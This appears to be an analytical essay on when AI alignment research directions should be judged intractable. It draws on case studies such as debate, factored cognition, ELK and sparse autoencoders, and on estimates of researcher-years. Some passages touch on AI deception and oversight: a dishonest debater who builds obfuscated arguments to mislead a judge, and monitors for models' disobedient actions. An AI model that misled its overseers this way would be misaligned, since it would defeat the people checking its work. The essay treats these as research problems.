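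Another critic said that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work before they did it, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, makes the related complaint that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simple baselines, they will keep those that do well on the measure, which may not be those that help anyone understand a model. The DeepMind researchers had already accepted part of this. They disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but agreed that some fraction of the field should do it.

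### How the decisions compare

| Announcement | What the group gave up | What it still believed in | Evidence it published | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2020 | Its main effort on the 2017 directions | Some of the underlying theory | Almost none | None published |
| Redwood, 2022 | The injury classifier | Adversarial training | Failure rates, examples and a list of its own mistakes | A target, but no published date or stopping point |
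| DeepMind, March 2025 | Basic research on sparse autoencoders | Finding the concepts in a model's activity | Full experiments, compared with a simple tool | A test, but no score that would end the work |
| DeepMind, December 2025 | Complete reverse-engineering as the team's goal | Other uses of a model's internals | Case studies | None for the old goal, two weeks for new projects |

Redwood and the March 2025 team distinguished the approach from the problem most clearly, each naming the narrow approach that had disappointed it and the broader aim it hadn't given up. Soares made the distinction too, but had to leave the question open. MIRI's later turn to policy and DeepMind's turn away from reverse-engineering were judgments about whole goals, both influenced largely by a sense of limited time.

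None of the groups published a stopping rule for its direction before starting. The March 2025 team came closest, because it chose a task and a rival tool and said beforehand which tool it expected to do better. Even so, each group decided when to give its verdict and on what grounds. Redwood could always have said that the next version would do better, and it published nothing that an outsider could have used to decide when to stop believing that.

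### How far to trust insiders

When a team abandons a direction it championed, that is evidence against the direction, but the evidence is weaker if the team would probably have abandoned a sound one too. Suppose a team would drop 90% of unsound directions by a certain date and only 10% of sound ones. If we thought its direction was 50% likely to be sound, learning that it quit should lower that to 10%. Now suppose the team believes a deadline is near, so it would drop 70% of sound directions for being too slow, and still 90% of unsound ones. Learning that it quit should then lower the probability only to 44%. MIRI cited a deadline, so its decision is weak evidence that its theory was wrong.

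Researchers can also give up an agenda because they lose hope. In 2020, MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about nearly every other group's proposals, and they said the failure of their own programme hadn't changed this. When people expect every approach to fail, their decision to abandon one is little evidence that it is intractable. This applies less to MIRI's leaders, who were initially hopeful about the 2017 directions.

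Other groups find a reason to switch to something new. By late 2025 the newest models raised new, little-studied questions for DeepMind's team, which would have been tempting even if its old work had been going well. The team denied that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google. Outsiders can't check that, but researchers outside the AI companies had been making the same arguments as the team for some time.

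Pressure to keep going is probably just as common. Admitting failure is embarrassing, and managers with a single project tend to continue it too long, as the record of small drug companies suggests. Redwood had recently announced a success when it wrote that its results were weak, and the DeepMind team had spent much of a year on the method it made a lower priority. Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the bad news, so their accounts of what went wrong are more believable than a rival's would be.

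Groups' explanations of why their agendas failed are less reliable than their measurements, so a funder should give the measurements more weight. Redwood blamed execution, Marks and Nanda interpreted the same experiment differently, and Soares declined to guess. The probe on reconstructed activity is evidence against sparse autoencoders however the team felt about them. Anyone who doubts Redwood's explanation can test it by training a larger classifier on blatant injuries, updating it after every batch of attacks, and checking whether it still misses exploding eyes.

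## Which directions failed because they came too early?

Redwood Research attributed its injury classifier's failure partly to using models that were too small. If that is right, the project was premature, meaning that it couldn't advance until some tool, model capability or theory became available. Years of work on a direction before then are little evidence of whether it can succeed.

### Which years count

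The belief formula multiplies the success rate by the number of failed researcher-years. If a new tool changes the rate, we multiply the researcher-years before and after it by their own rates and add the results. Suppose a field has worked for 110 researcher-years without success and had the tool for only the last 10. Suppose also that a sound direction has a success rate of 0.02 per researcher-year once the tool exists. The table starts from a 50% belief that the direction is sound.

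| Success rate before the tool | Belief after 110 failed years |
|---|---|
| 0.02 (the tool makes no difference) | 0.10 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 |
| 0 (nothing could work without it) | 0.45 |

Usually nobody is sure whether the tool matters. Suppose the old rate was equally likely to be 0.02 or 0. A sound direction then had a 46% chance of failing for all 110 years, and our belief that it is sound falls to 32%. If it is sound, the probability that it needed the tool rises from 50% to 88%, because otherwise it would probably have succeeded by now. So a supporter can reasonably become more confident that something was missing and less confident in the direction itself.

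Once the tool exists, failures count in full. After another 100 failed years, the belief in the bottom row would also be 0.10.

### Splitting a question among many people

Ought, a nonprofit research group, worked on factored cognition, which means answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for people who don't know the big picture (Ought, 2018). If people can check every piece, they may be able to trust an answer that none of them could check as a whole. Ought used human participants in place of AI systems and planned to automate their work gradually (Ought, 2019).

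By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants working a combined 150-plus hours a week. It had switched from having them break up tasks to having them break up the evaluation of an expert's work, with judges who could read only 650 characters. In later Ought experiments, participants evaluated structured arguments one step at a time. They exposed some false claims by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

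Ought's effort was small. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333, which would pay for about eight researcher-years at $200,000 each. Ought then turned to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

In a related experiment, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, people worked on problems in short turns, each passing the work to the next person. One problem needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Problems without such an obviously separate piece are harder to hand over.

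Language models can now do the work for which Ought lacked cheap workers. In 2019, Ought's attempt to have models break up complex questions reached 30% accuracy on a standard set of questions. Two years later, OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a book and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. For about 5% of books, the final summary was as good as one written by a person.

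Today's agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, but this doesn't always help. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test on a different set of open mathematical conjectures, in which an agent that could delegate work and keep notes and a to-do list did no better than a basic one. The result doesn't refute factored cognition, because the test measured accuracy, whereas Ought wanted answers that people could check.

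The disagreement about single steps is still an obstacle. If a judge is right about each step 90% of the time and her errors are independent, she is right about all five steps of an argument only 59% of the time. A model can evaluate a step a thousand times for very little money, but repetition doesn't remove a mistake that it makes every time. Ought's results are therefore weak evidence against factored cognition as a whole and somewhat better evidence that judging steps in isolation is hard.

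### Debates before there were debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a person then judge which gave the most true and useful information. It showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle a far larger class of questions than by checking answers directly. No language model of the time could argue a case well, so the experiment used images. Two agents argued over a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

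Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that debate is closely related to Christiano's iterated amplification, which builds answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. Her team had to use people as the debaters. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from the second half of 2019 on getting correct answers from experts when the judge is not an expert.

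In a follow-up, Barnes and Christiano found a serious problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is false, but the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one of the same length.

By 2023 researchers no longer needed people to play the AI systems. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes research in which the two debaters were usually copies of one model. Other teams worked on reading comprehension, where the debaters have read a story that the judge hasn't. They compared debate with consultancy, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains is a setup where a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In both debate and consultancy, the debaters or adviser may show the judge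 verified quotations, and a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time.

Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker language models 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which was the hope behind the 2018 proposal.

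Debate has helped less on other tasks. When Google DeepMind researchers extended the tests to mathematics, coding and other subjects in 2024, debate still beat consultancy, but it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 that debate would let an overseer succeed about 52% of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a gap that in chess would normally give the stronger player about 91% of the points. Obfuscated arguments also remained a problem after capable models arrived. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a form of debate that avoids the problem, but their proof assumes that the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in how probable each step is.

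The early experiments on debate came too early to show whether AI debate works, but they could still show how it might fail. Barnes and Christiano found an obstacle by working with a handful of people, years before anyone could have found it with models. A funder who thinks a direction is premature may therefore still want a small team to study questions that don't depend on the missing tool.

### Neural networks before 2012

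In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with one adjustable layer can't make some simple distinctions. They also guessed that adding layers wouldn't help much, but said that others should test this. Funding and interest declined afterward.

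Before 1986, there was no widely known way to train a neural network with several layers. That year backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error, became well known. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network with about 10,000 adjustable values on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The training took three days. By the late 1990s, descendants of that network were reading a substantial share of American cheques. But other methods did as well or better on photographs of ordinary objects, and most researchers abandoned neural networks again.

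In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network of a broadly similar design on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It had 60 million adjustable values, and training took five or six days on two graphics processors. With five guesses per photograph, it was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry in the competition. They correctly predicted that faster processors and larger datasets would improve the results further.

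The direction was therefore premature twice, first because it lacked a training method and later because it lacked data and computing power. By the mid-1990s there had been many failures, but many researchers attributed them to training getting stuck in poor solutions, which turned out to be a minor problem with large networks.

Leaving the direction in 1995 was still a sensible decision for many people. Someone with a five-year grant would have seen little benefit from tools that were 17 years away. The case shows that a long run of failure can be weak evidence that a direction is unsound, but we remember it because the direction succeeded. Less has been written about directions that waited for a tool and then failed anyway.

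### Old mathematical problems and new AI systems

Mathematicians can now see what happens when a new tool is tried on many old problems at once. *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom picked from his index of Erdős problems, all of them open in August 2026. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

In September Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, settled two, and the other four models settled none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five. One of these was a conjecture about sets of numbers that Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18, which Astra disproved.

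Astra disproved another conjecture, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six of its attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each. The argument is elementary, but Erdős and his colleagues had suspected the conjecture was true. People probably failed for decades more because they were trying to prove it than because of any barrier to disproving it.

According to Epoch's page for *FrontierMath Erdős*, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. So at least a quarter of these problems, which were chosen for difficulty, were solvable all along. The count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it reflects how many of the problems can be solved rather than a particular model's success rate.

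The unsolved problems are not yet strong evidence of intractability. By September, Epoch had made 172 further attempts at 56 of the 63 problems that Astra hadn't solved, or about three each, and all failed. But Astra had solved two other problems in only one of three attempts each. At that success rate, three attempts at a problem would all fail 30% of the time, so three failures should lower a 50% belief that Astra can solve a problem to about 23%. By the end of October, others or later attempts had settled 12 of the 63.

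Earlier results were much weaker. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (early 2026) reports success rates of one to two per cent, mostly on easier problems, in a database of AI attempts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a system called Aletheia that tried 700 supposedly open Erdős problems, solved four by itself, and found that nine already had solutions in obscure papers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against counting this as 13 successes in 700, because the 13 include old proofs as well as new ones and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

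When AI solves an open problem, that doesn't always mean the problem was intractable before AI. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one Erdős problem solved by a model had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for schoolchildren. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website appeared. Such problems had been open for many years, but researchers had spent almost no time on them.

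Other failures look more like the result of a missing input. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI system solved a 2019 conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed and tried several times to prove. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem with a long literature. According to Quanta Magazine, the disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days mathematicians had used related techniques on other problems. The technique already existed, so the field lacked somebody who knew both subjects and tried combining them.

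A striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to settle it but had produced a partial result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. A day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had verified it.

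Bergal estimated that conjectures have a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, 167 years without a proof should have lowered a 50% belief that the Riemann hypothesis was provable only to 27%. The drop should have been smaller still, because many experts spent little time on the problem. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that they saw no clear path to a proof, so they had in effect judged the problem premature. It is too soon to know whether the proof needed a new idea or only a very long search, because it runs to about 17 million lines of code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest.

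These results don't carry over directly to alignment, where most directions have no checker like Lean to reject an AI system's bad ideas. Better models may help least with directions where researchers can't tell a good answer from one that is only convincing, such as ELK.

### Signs that a direction is waiting for something

The clearest sign that a direction came too early is that people can name the missing input and say why the work needs it. Ought could name its missing input, since its plan depended on models that could do the participants' jobs. "We need a conceptual breakthrough" is much less informative, because it applies to almost any stuck problem. But a direction can be premature even when nobody can name the missing input. For example, few mathematicians in 2015 would have named language models as the missing input for the Erdős problems.

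The evidence that a direction came too early is better if small versions of the work improve as the input does. Accuracy in debate experiments rose with the skill of the debaters, and neural networks improved with more data and computing power. A team can often test this with little work by running its method with a quarter, a half and all of its current input. If a monitor scores the same with 500 training examples as with 2,000, a shortage of examples probably isn't what limits it.

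When several groups using different methods stall at the same point, this suggests a shared obstacle outside any one team's control. An impossible problem would also stop them all there, so the pattern supports "too early" only if there is also some evidence that the missing input would help.

Alignment directions that come too early often need a more capable model, but the arrival of that model may also bring the deployment of dangerous systems closer. If a direction needs ten researcher-years of work after the model appears, and developers deploy dangerous systems one year later, a team of three will finish too late even if the direction is sound. A funder could shorten the delay by preparing test sets and software in advance, or by arranging early access to new models.

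### When "too early" is an excuse

The claim that a direction failed because it came too early is hard to refute if its supporters don't say exactly what was missing. They should therefore state in advance what the direction needs in order to work, in terms an outsider can check, and set a date to reassess it.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down as logical rules. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules. By 2017 Cyc had roughly 24 million and still lacked the general common sense he had hoped for. Because he had given a number, others could see that even about a hundred times as many rules as he had estimated were not enough.

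Suppose a direction fails, a supporter says it will work once some condition is met, and the field meets that condition. The direction fails again, so she names another condition. If a sound direction had a 60% chance of success each time the field met one of her conditions, three such failures should lower a 50% belief that the direction is sound to 6%. Research on neural networks continued after supporters named a second condition because backpropagation had succeeded on small tasks and results improved with scale. A direction that gains nothing when its first condition is met deserves less patience than neural networks did.

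For the foundation's monitors, the note might say that the team is pausing until two commercial models have each produced at least 200 disobedient actions that no researcher staged, and that the foundation will check on 1 March 2028. If the models have produced that many by then, the foundation pays two people for a year to build one monitor and test it on a model they haven't seen. If that monitor does no better than the first nine, timing was probably not the problem, and the foundation drops the approach. If the models haven't produced enough, the foundation may extend the pause once, to a new date, and must write down why it expects the next two years to be different.

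## How many researcher-years have alignment directions had?

To judge a direction by its failures, we need to know how many researcher-years it has had, but few alignment directions have a published figure. Existing surveys count the people working in a single year, so we have to estimate totals from those counts.

### The whole field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Its author listed 70 organisations and guessed each one's headcount after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The best-fitting curve grows by 21% a year. At that rate, the field put in about 3,300 researcher-years from 2010 to the end of 2025, half of them after the middle of 2022.

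Readers pointed out that the method assumes every organisation has always had its present staff, so Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, counts as having had 30 safety researchers from the start. This overcount has little effect on the total, because the years before 2016 contribute only about 350 researcher-years. Another reader noticed that each update of the dataset had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true count could be 50–100% higher, or 5,000 to 6,600 researcher-years.

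The count also depends on who qualifies as an alignment researcher. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on the "iterative alignment" agenda alone, which covers the routine adjustment of models until they behave better. That is nearly as many people as the other count gives for the whole field.

Arb Research's figures are rough. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The review's *Methodology* page says that people can appear under several agendas, so adding up the headcounts could count some people more than once, and that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". A reader of the version posted on the discussion site LessWrong, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, reported that one entry listed three outputs under titles that didn't exist.

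### Five directions side by side

For three of the five directions in the table, the estimate starts from Arb Research's 2025 headcounts: 20–40 people for extracting latent knowledge (ELK), 50–100 for sparse coding (mostly sparse autoencoders), and 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems. The estimate assumes that the number of people has grown by 21% a year since 2021 for ELK and since 2023 for sparse coding, and that the learning-theoretic agenda has had three people since 2020. The ELK row also includes the roughly 28 researcher-years behind ARC's report, contest and later work, which Arb Research lists separately.

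No survey covers MIRI's 2017 directions. MIRI's whole budget for 2020 would have paid for about 37 researcher-years at $200,000 each. If MIRI spent that much in each of the four years and a third of it went to these directions, they received about 50 researcher-years. The range in the table comes from varying that share from a tenth to two-thirds.

| Direction | Researcher-years (range) | Basis | Distinct approaches |
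|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against altered images | 830 (410–1,650) | 1,652 papers at 3 to 12 months each | 3 families |
| Sparse autoencoders | 190 (125–250) | Arb Research, 2023–2025 | 1 |
| ELK | 130 (85–200) | Arb Research, 2021–2025, plus ARC | 4 to 7 |
| MIRI's 2017 directions | 50 (15–100) | Guess from MIRI's budget | Unknown, 3 strands announced |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 18 (9–36) | Arb Research, 2020–2025 | 1 |

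The next table applies the constant-rate and log-uniform models to the middle estimates. The constant-rate model uses a 50% initial belief that the direction is sound and a success rate of 0.02. A tenfold error in the rate has the same effect as a tenfold error in the years. A tenfold change in the starting odds moves the initial belief to 9% or 91%. The last column uses the log-uniform model, with a 50% chance that the problem is soluble and a difficulty between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years.

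| Direction | Constant rate | Rate or years ten times lower | Rate or years ten times higher | Starting belief 9% | Starting belief 91% | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defences | under 0.1% | 16% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 34% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2% | 41% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 18% | 38% |
| ELK | 7% | 44% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 43% | 39% |
| MIRI's 2017 directions | 27% | 48% | under 0.1% | 4% | 79% | 42% |
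| Learning-theoretic agenda | 41% | 49% | 3% | 7% | 87% | 44% |

For ELK, a tenfold change in the assumed rate can move the belief from nearly zero to 44%, so the constant-rate model is uninformative without a good reason for the chosen rate. The log-uniform model is much less sensitive to the number of failed years. Ten times as many would lower any belief in its column by only six to eight percentage points. But its result for ELK still ranges from 6% to 87%, depending on the starting belief.

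A 50% belief falls below 25% once the rate multiplied by the years exceeds about 1.1. That takes 55 failed researcher-years at a rate of 0.02, 550 at 0.002, and 5,500 at 0.0002. Only the image defences pass 550, and no direction in the table comes near 5,500. The image defences' record is therefore the only one long enough to matter under a wide range of assumptions, but most of that work went into variants of adversarial training. Scores also rose a good deal, so "failure" here means only that no model matches people.

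The 190 researcher-years of work on sparse autoencoders matter to anyone who expected the method to produce quick results, but the experiments in which simple tools beat autoencoders are better evidence. We cannot conclude much about MIRI's 2017 directions or the learning-theoretic agenda because their records are too short.

For ELK, the count depends on which researcher-years were failed attempts at the worst-case problem. Most of the 130 went into experiments on questions whose answers people can check, and many of those experiments succeeded, so those years shouldn't count as failures. At a rate of 0.02 per researcher-year, counting only ARC's 28 years makes the probability that ELK is tractable 36% instead of 7%.

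In the log-uniform model, each direction has about a 3% chance of success if its total effort doubles. But doubling takes 18 researcher-years for the learning-theoretic agenda and 830 for image defences. A funder who knows nothing more about either direction and values them equally should put the next 18 researcher-years into the learning-theoretic agenda.

### Do researchers add up?

Nate Soares argues that each able newcomer to alignment follows a separate intuition and starts a new line of work instead of speeding up an old one. If he is right, 3,300 researcher-years in the field shouldn't count as 3,300 years of work on any one direction.

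Suppose 470 people each spent seven years on an idea of their own. At a rate of 0.02, seven failed years lower the belief in any one idea only from 50% to 47%. But 470 separate failures are stronger evidence about the problem. If the problem were solvable and each idea had even a 0.5% chance of solving it within those seven years, the chance that all of them would fail is only 9%. Soares's claim therefore weakens the evidence against each direction and strengthens the evidence that the problem is hard, provided the ideas were independent.

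Sparse autoencoders are a partial counterexample. Dozens of people worked on the same method, and Arb Research lists 44 outputs for sparse coding in one year. Researchers can evidently build on each other's work when they share a method and a score. But the score was a poor guide to what they wanted to know, as Google DeepMind's team later concluded. Soares could therefore reply that researchers' efforts accumulate only on problems with convenient measurements.

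A proper test of whether researchers' efforts add up would need a small team working on a hard problem. The leaders of a group such as ARC could name a result and forecast when their present team would reach it, and a funder could then quadruple the staff for two years. If the larger team reaches the result much sooner than forecast, the researchers' efforts add up. If the new people start their own projects instead, Soares is right, at least about that group.

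### Is most of the effort on the easy parts?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth describes two newcomers with short grants. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small but tangible results, and continues to get funding. Neither has made a mistake, but after many such choices most of the field is working on whatever yields results.

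Wentworth also thinks that people turn away from hard problems before looking at them properly. Carol, his third example, notices that someone could tamper with the sensors that an AI's overseers rely on, and wonders whether a solution could work without reliable sensors. She doesn't see where to start, so she goes back to an easier version and then comes up with a reason for having done so. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see where to start.

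If Wentworth is right, the total greatly overstates the effort spent on the hard problems. Suppose they received 5% of the field's 3,300 researcher-years, or 165. At a rate of 0.002 per researcher-year, that lowers a 50% belief that they are soluble only to 42%. Someone who accepts his account of the field therefore has less reason than most to call them intractable. The surveys may also miss some of the work on these problems. Alice's months on ELK, for example, produced nothing that Arb Research could have listed.

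Wentworth assumes that most researchers work on the easy parts, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He concedes that, under his selection model, the easy parts might also be the right ones to work on. One reviewer of his post thought that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritisation by tractability, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's point that most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer praised the post but thought that researchers with well-developed taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the problem.

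To test Wentworth's claim, someone could follow one year's intake of a programme like MATS and record what each person works on at the start and three years later. His model predicts that people will move steadily from hard problems to easy ones, that few will move back, and that results from the easy problems will rarely help with the hard ones. If his critics are right, researchers making serious attempts on the hard problems should keep using tools developed on the easy ones. Whoever classifies the problems as hard or easy would have to do so before seeing the results.

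### Is this about what so few people could have done?

Many people reply that we should expect slow progress from a field this small and young. The field has had 3,000 to 7,000 researcher-years in total, close to the rough estimate for P versus NP. That problem is still open, but few people conclude from this that it can't be settled.

In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, its author makes a more hopeful version of the argument, saying that a few thousand talented and focused people have made progress on major technical problems before. He got the headcounts for his historical examples from ChatGPT. They range from one, for Isaac Newton's discovery of the law of gravitation, to about 400,000, for the Apollo programme. With examples that far apart, almost any amount of progress by 600 people looks normal.

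The reply can be tested if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort produces the same amount of progress. The field's total effort doubled between mid-2022 and the end of 2025, so that period should have produced as much progress as all the years before it. A panel could list the main alignment problems as people understood them in 2022 and judge how far each had moved before and after that date. Progress on making today's models behave well would probably meet that standard. If the panel found that the hard problems had barely moved in either period, a shortage of researchers would explain the lack of progress only if few of the 600 had been working on those problems, as Wentworth claims.

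### Counting AI labour

Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies. It labels the figure "Not counting the AIs", an exclusion that is becoming harder to justify.

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents worked on ten known faults, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, the agents proposed extra training and data for a finished model, tested the result on several public safety benchmarks, and tried again. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same benchmarks.

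The best automated methods reduced all ten faults and outperformed the human researchers' methods. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve their results.

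The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise while each person had one attempt. The gap between 85% and 20% therefore reflects repeated testing as well as any difference in skill. The 28 people together spent at most 224 hours, or about a ninth of a researcher-year. Nobody knows how long people would have taken to reach 85%, so we can't use the study to convert the agents' work into researcher-years.

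The choice of faults also limits what the result shows. Each fault already had public benchmarks, so an agent could find out at once whether a change had helped. Anthropic reported a similar success earlier in 2026, when agents beat human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. That was an open research problem, but agents could also score their attempts at it.

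*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues against extending these results to the whole field, because alignment involves many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and automated research on them may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Undetected errors would be worse than a visible failure, because they would leave people confident in a system that isn't aligned. For example, suppose agents propose 1,000 solutions to a problem like ELK, and 10 of them work. If the reviewers accept all 10 and wrongly accept 5% of the others, about five in six of the accepted solutions are wrong.

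One way to count AI labour is by the time a skilled person would have needed for the same work, with a separate conversion rate for each kind of task. An agent's week might equal a researcher-year on a fault with a good benchmark, but almost nothing on a question whose answer nobody can check. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, so a thousand failed runs may cover only a handful of distinct approaches. Agents' negative results also need checking, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied rejected good hypotheses after weak tests.

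A verdict based only on human effort may soon be out of date for a direction that has a trustworthy score. Suppose people have put 50 researcher-years into such a direction without success. At a rate of 0.02 per researcher-year, that lowers a 50% belief that the direction is tractable to 27%. If agents then do the equivalent of another 100 researcher-years in a few months and also fail, the belief falls to 5%. The agents' work would provide twice as much evidence as all the human work before it, so a funder should usually pay for an automated trial before closing such a direction.

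The same agents would help little with directions that have no score, such as ELK in the worst case, and most of the recorded effort on those directions would still be human. Agents may also draw people away from these directions. If Bob can now produce ten tangible results in the time he used to need for one, funders may have even less patience with someone who spends months on ELK without a result.
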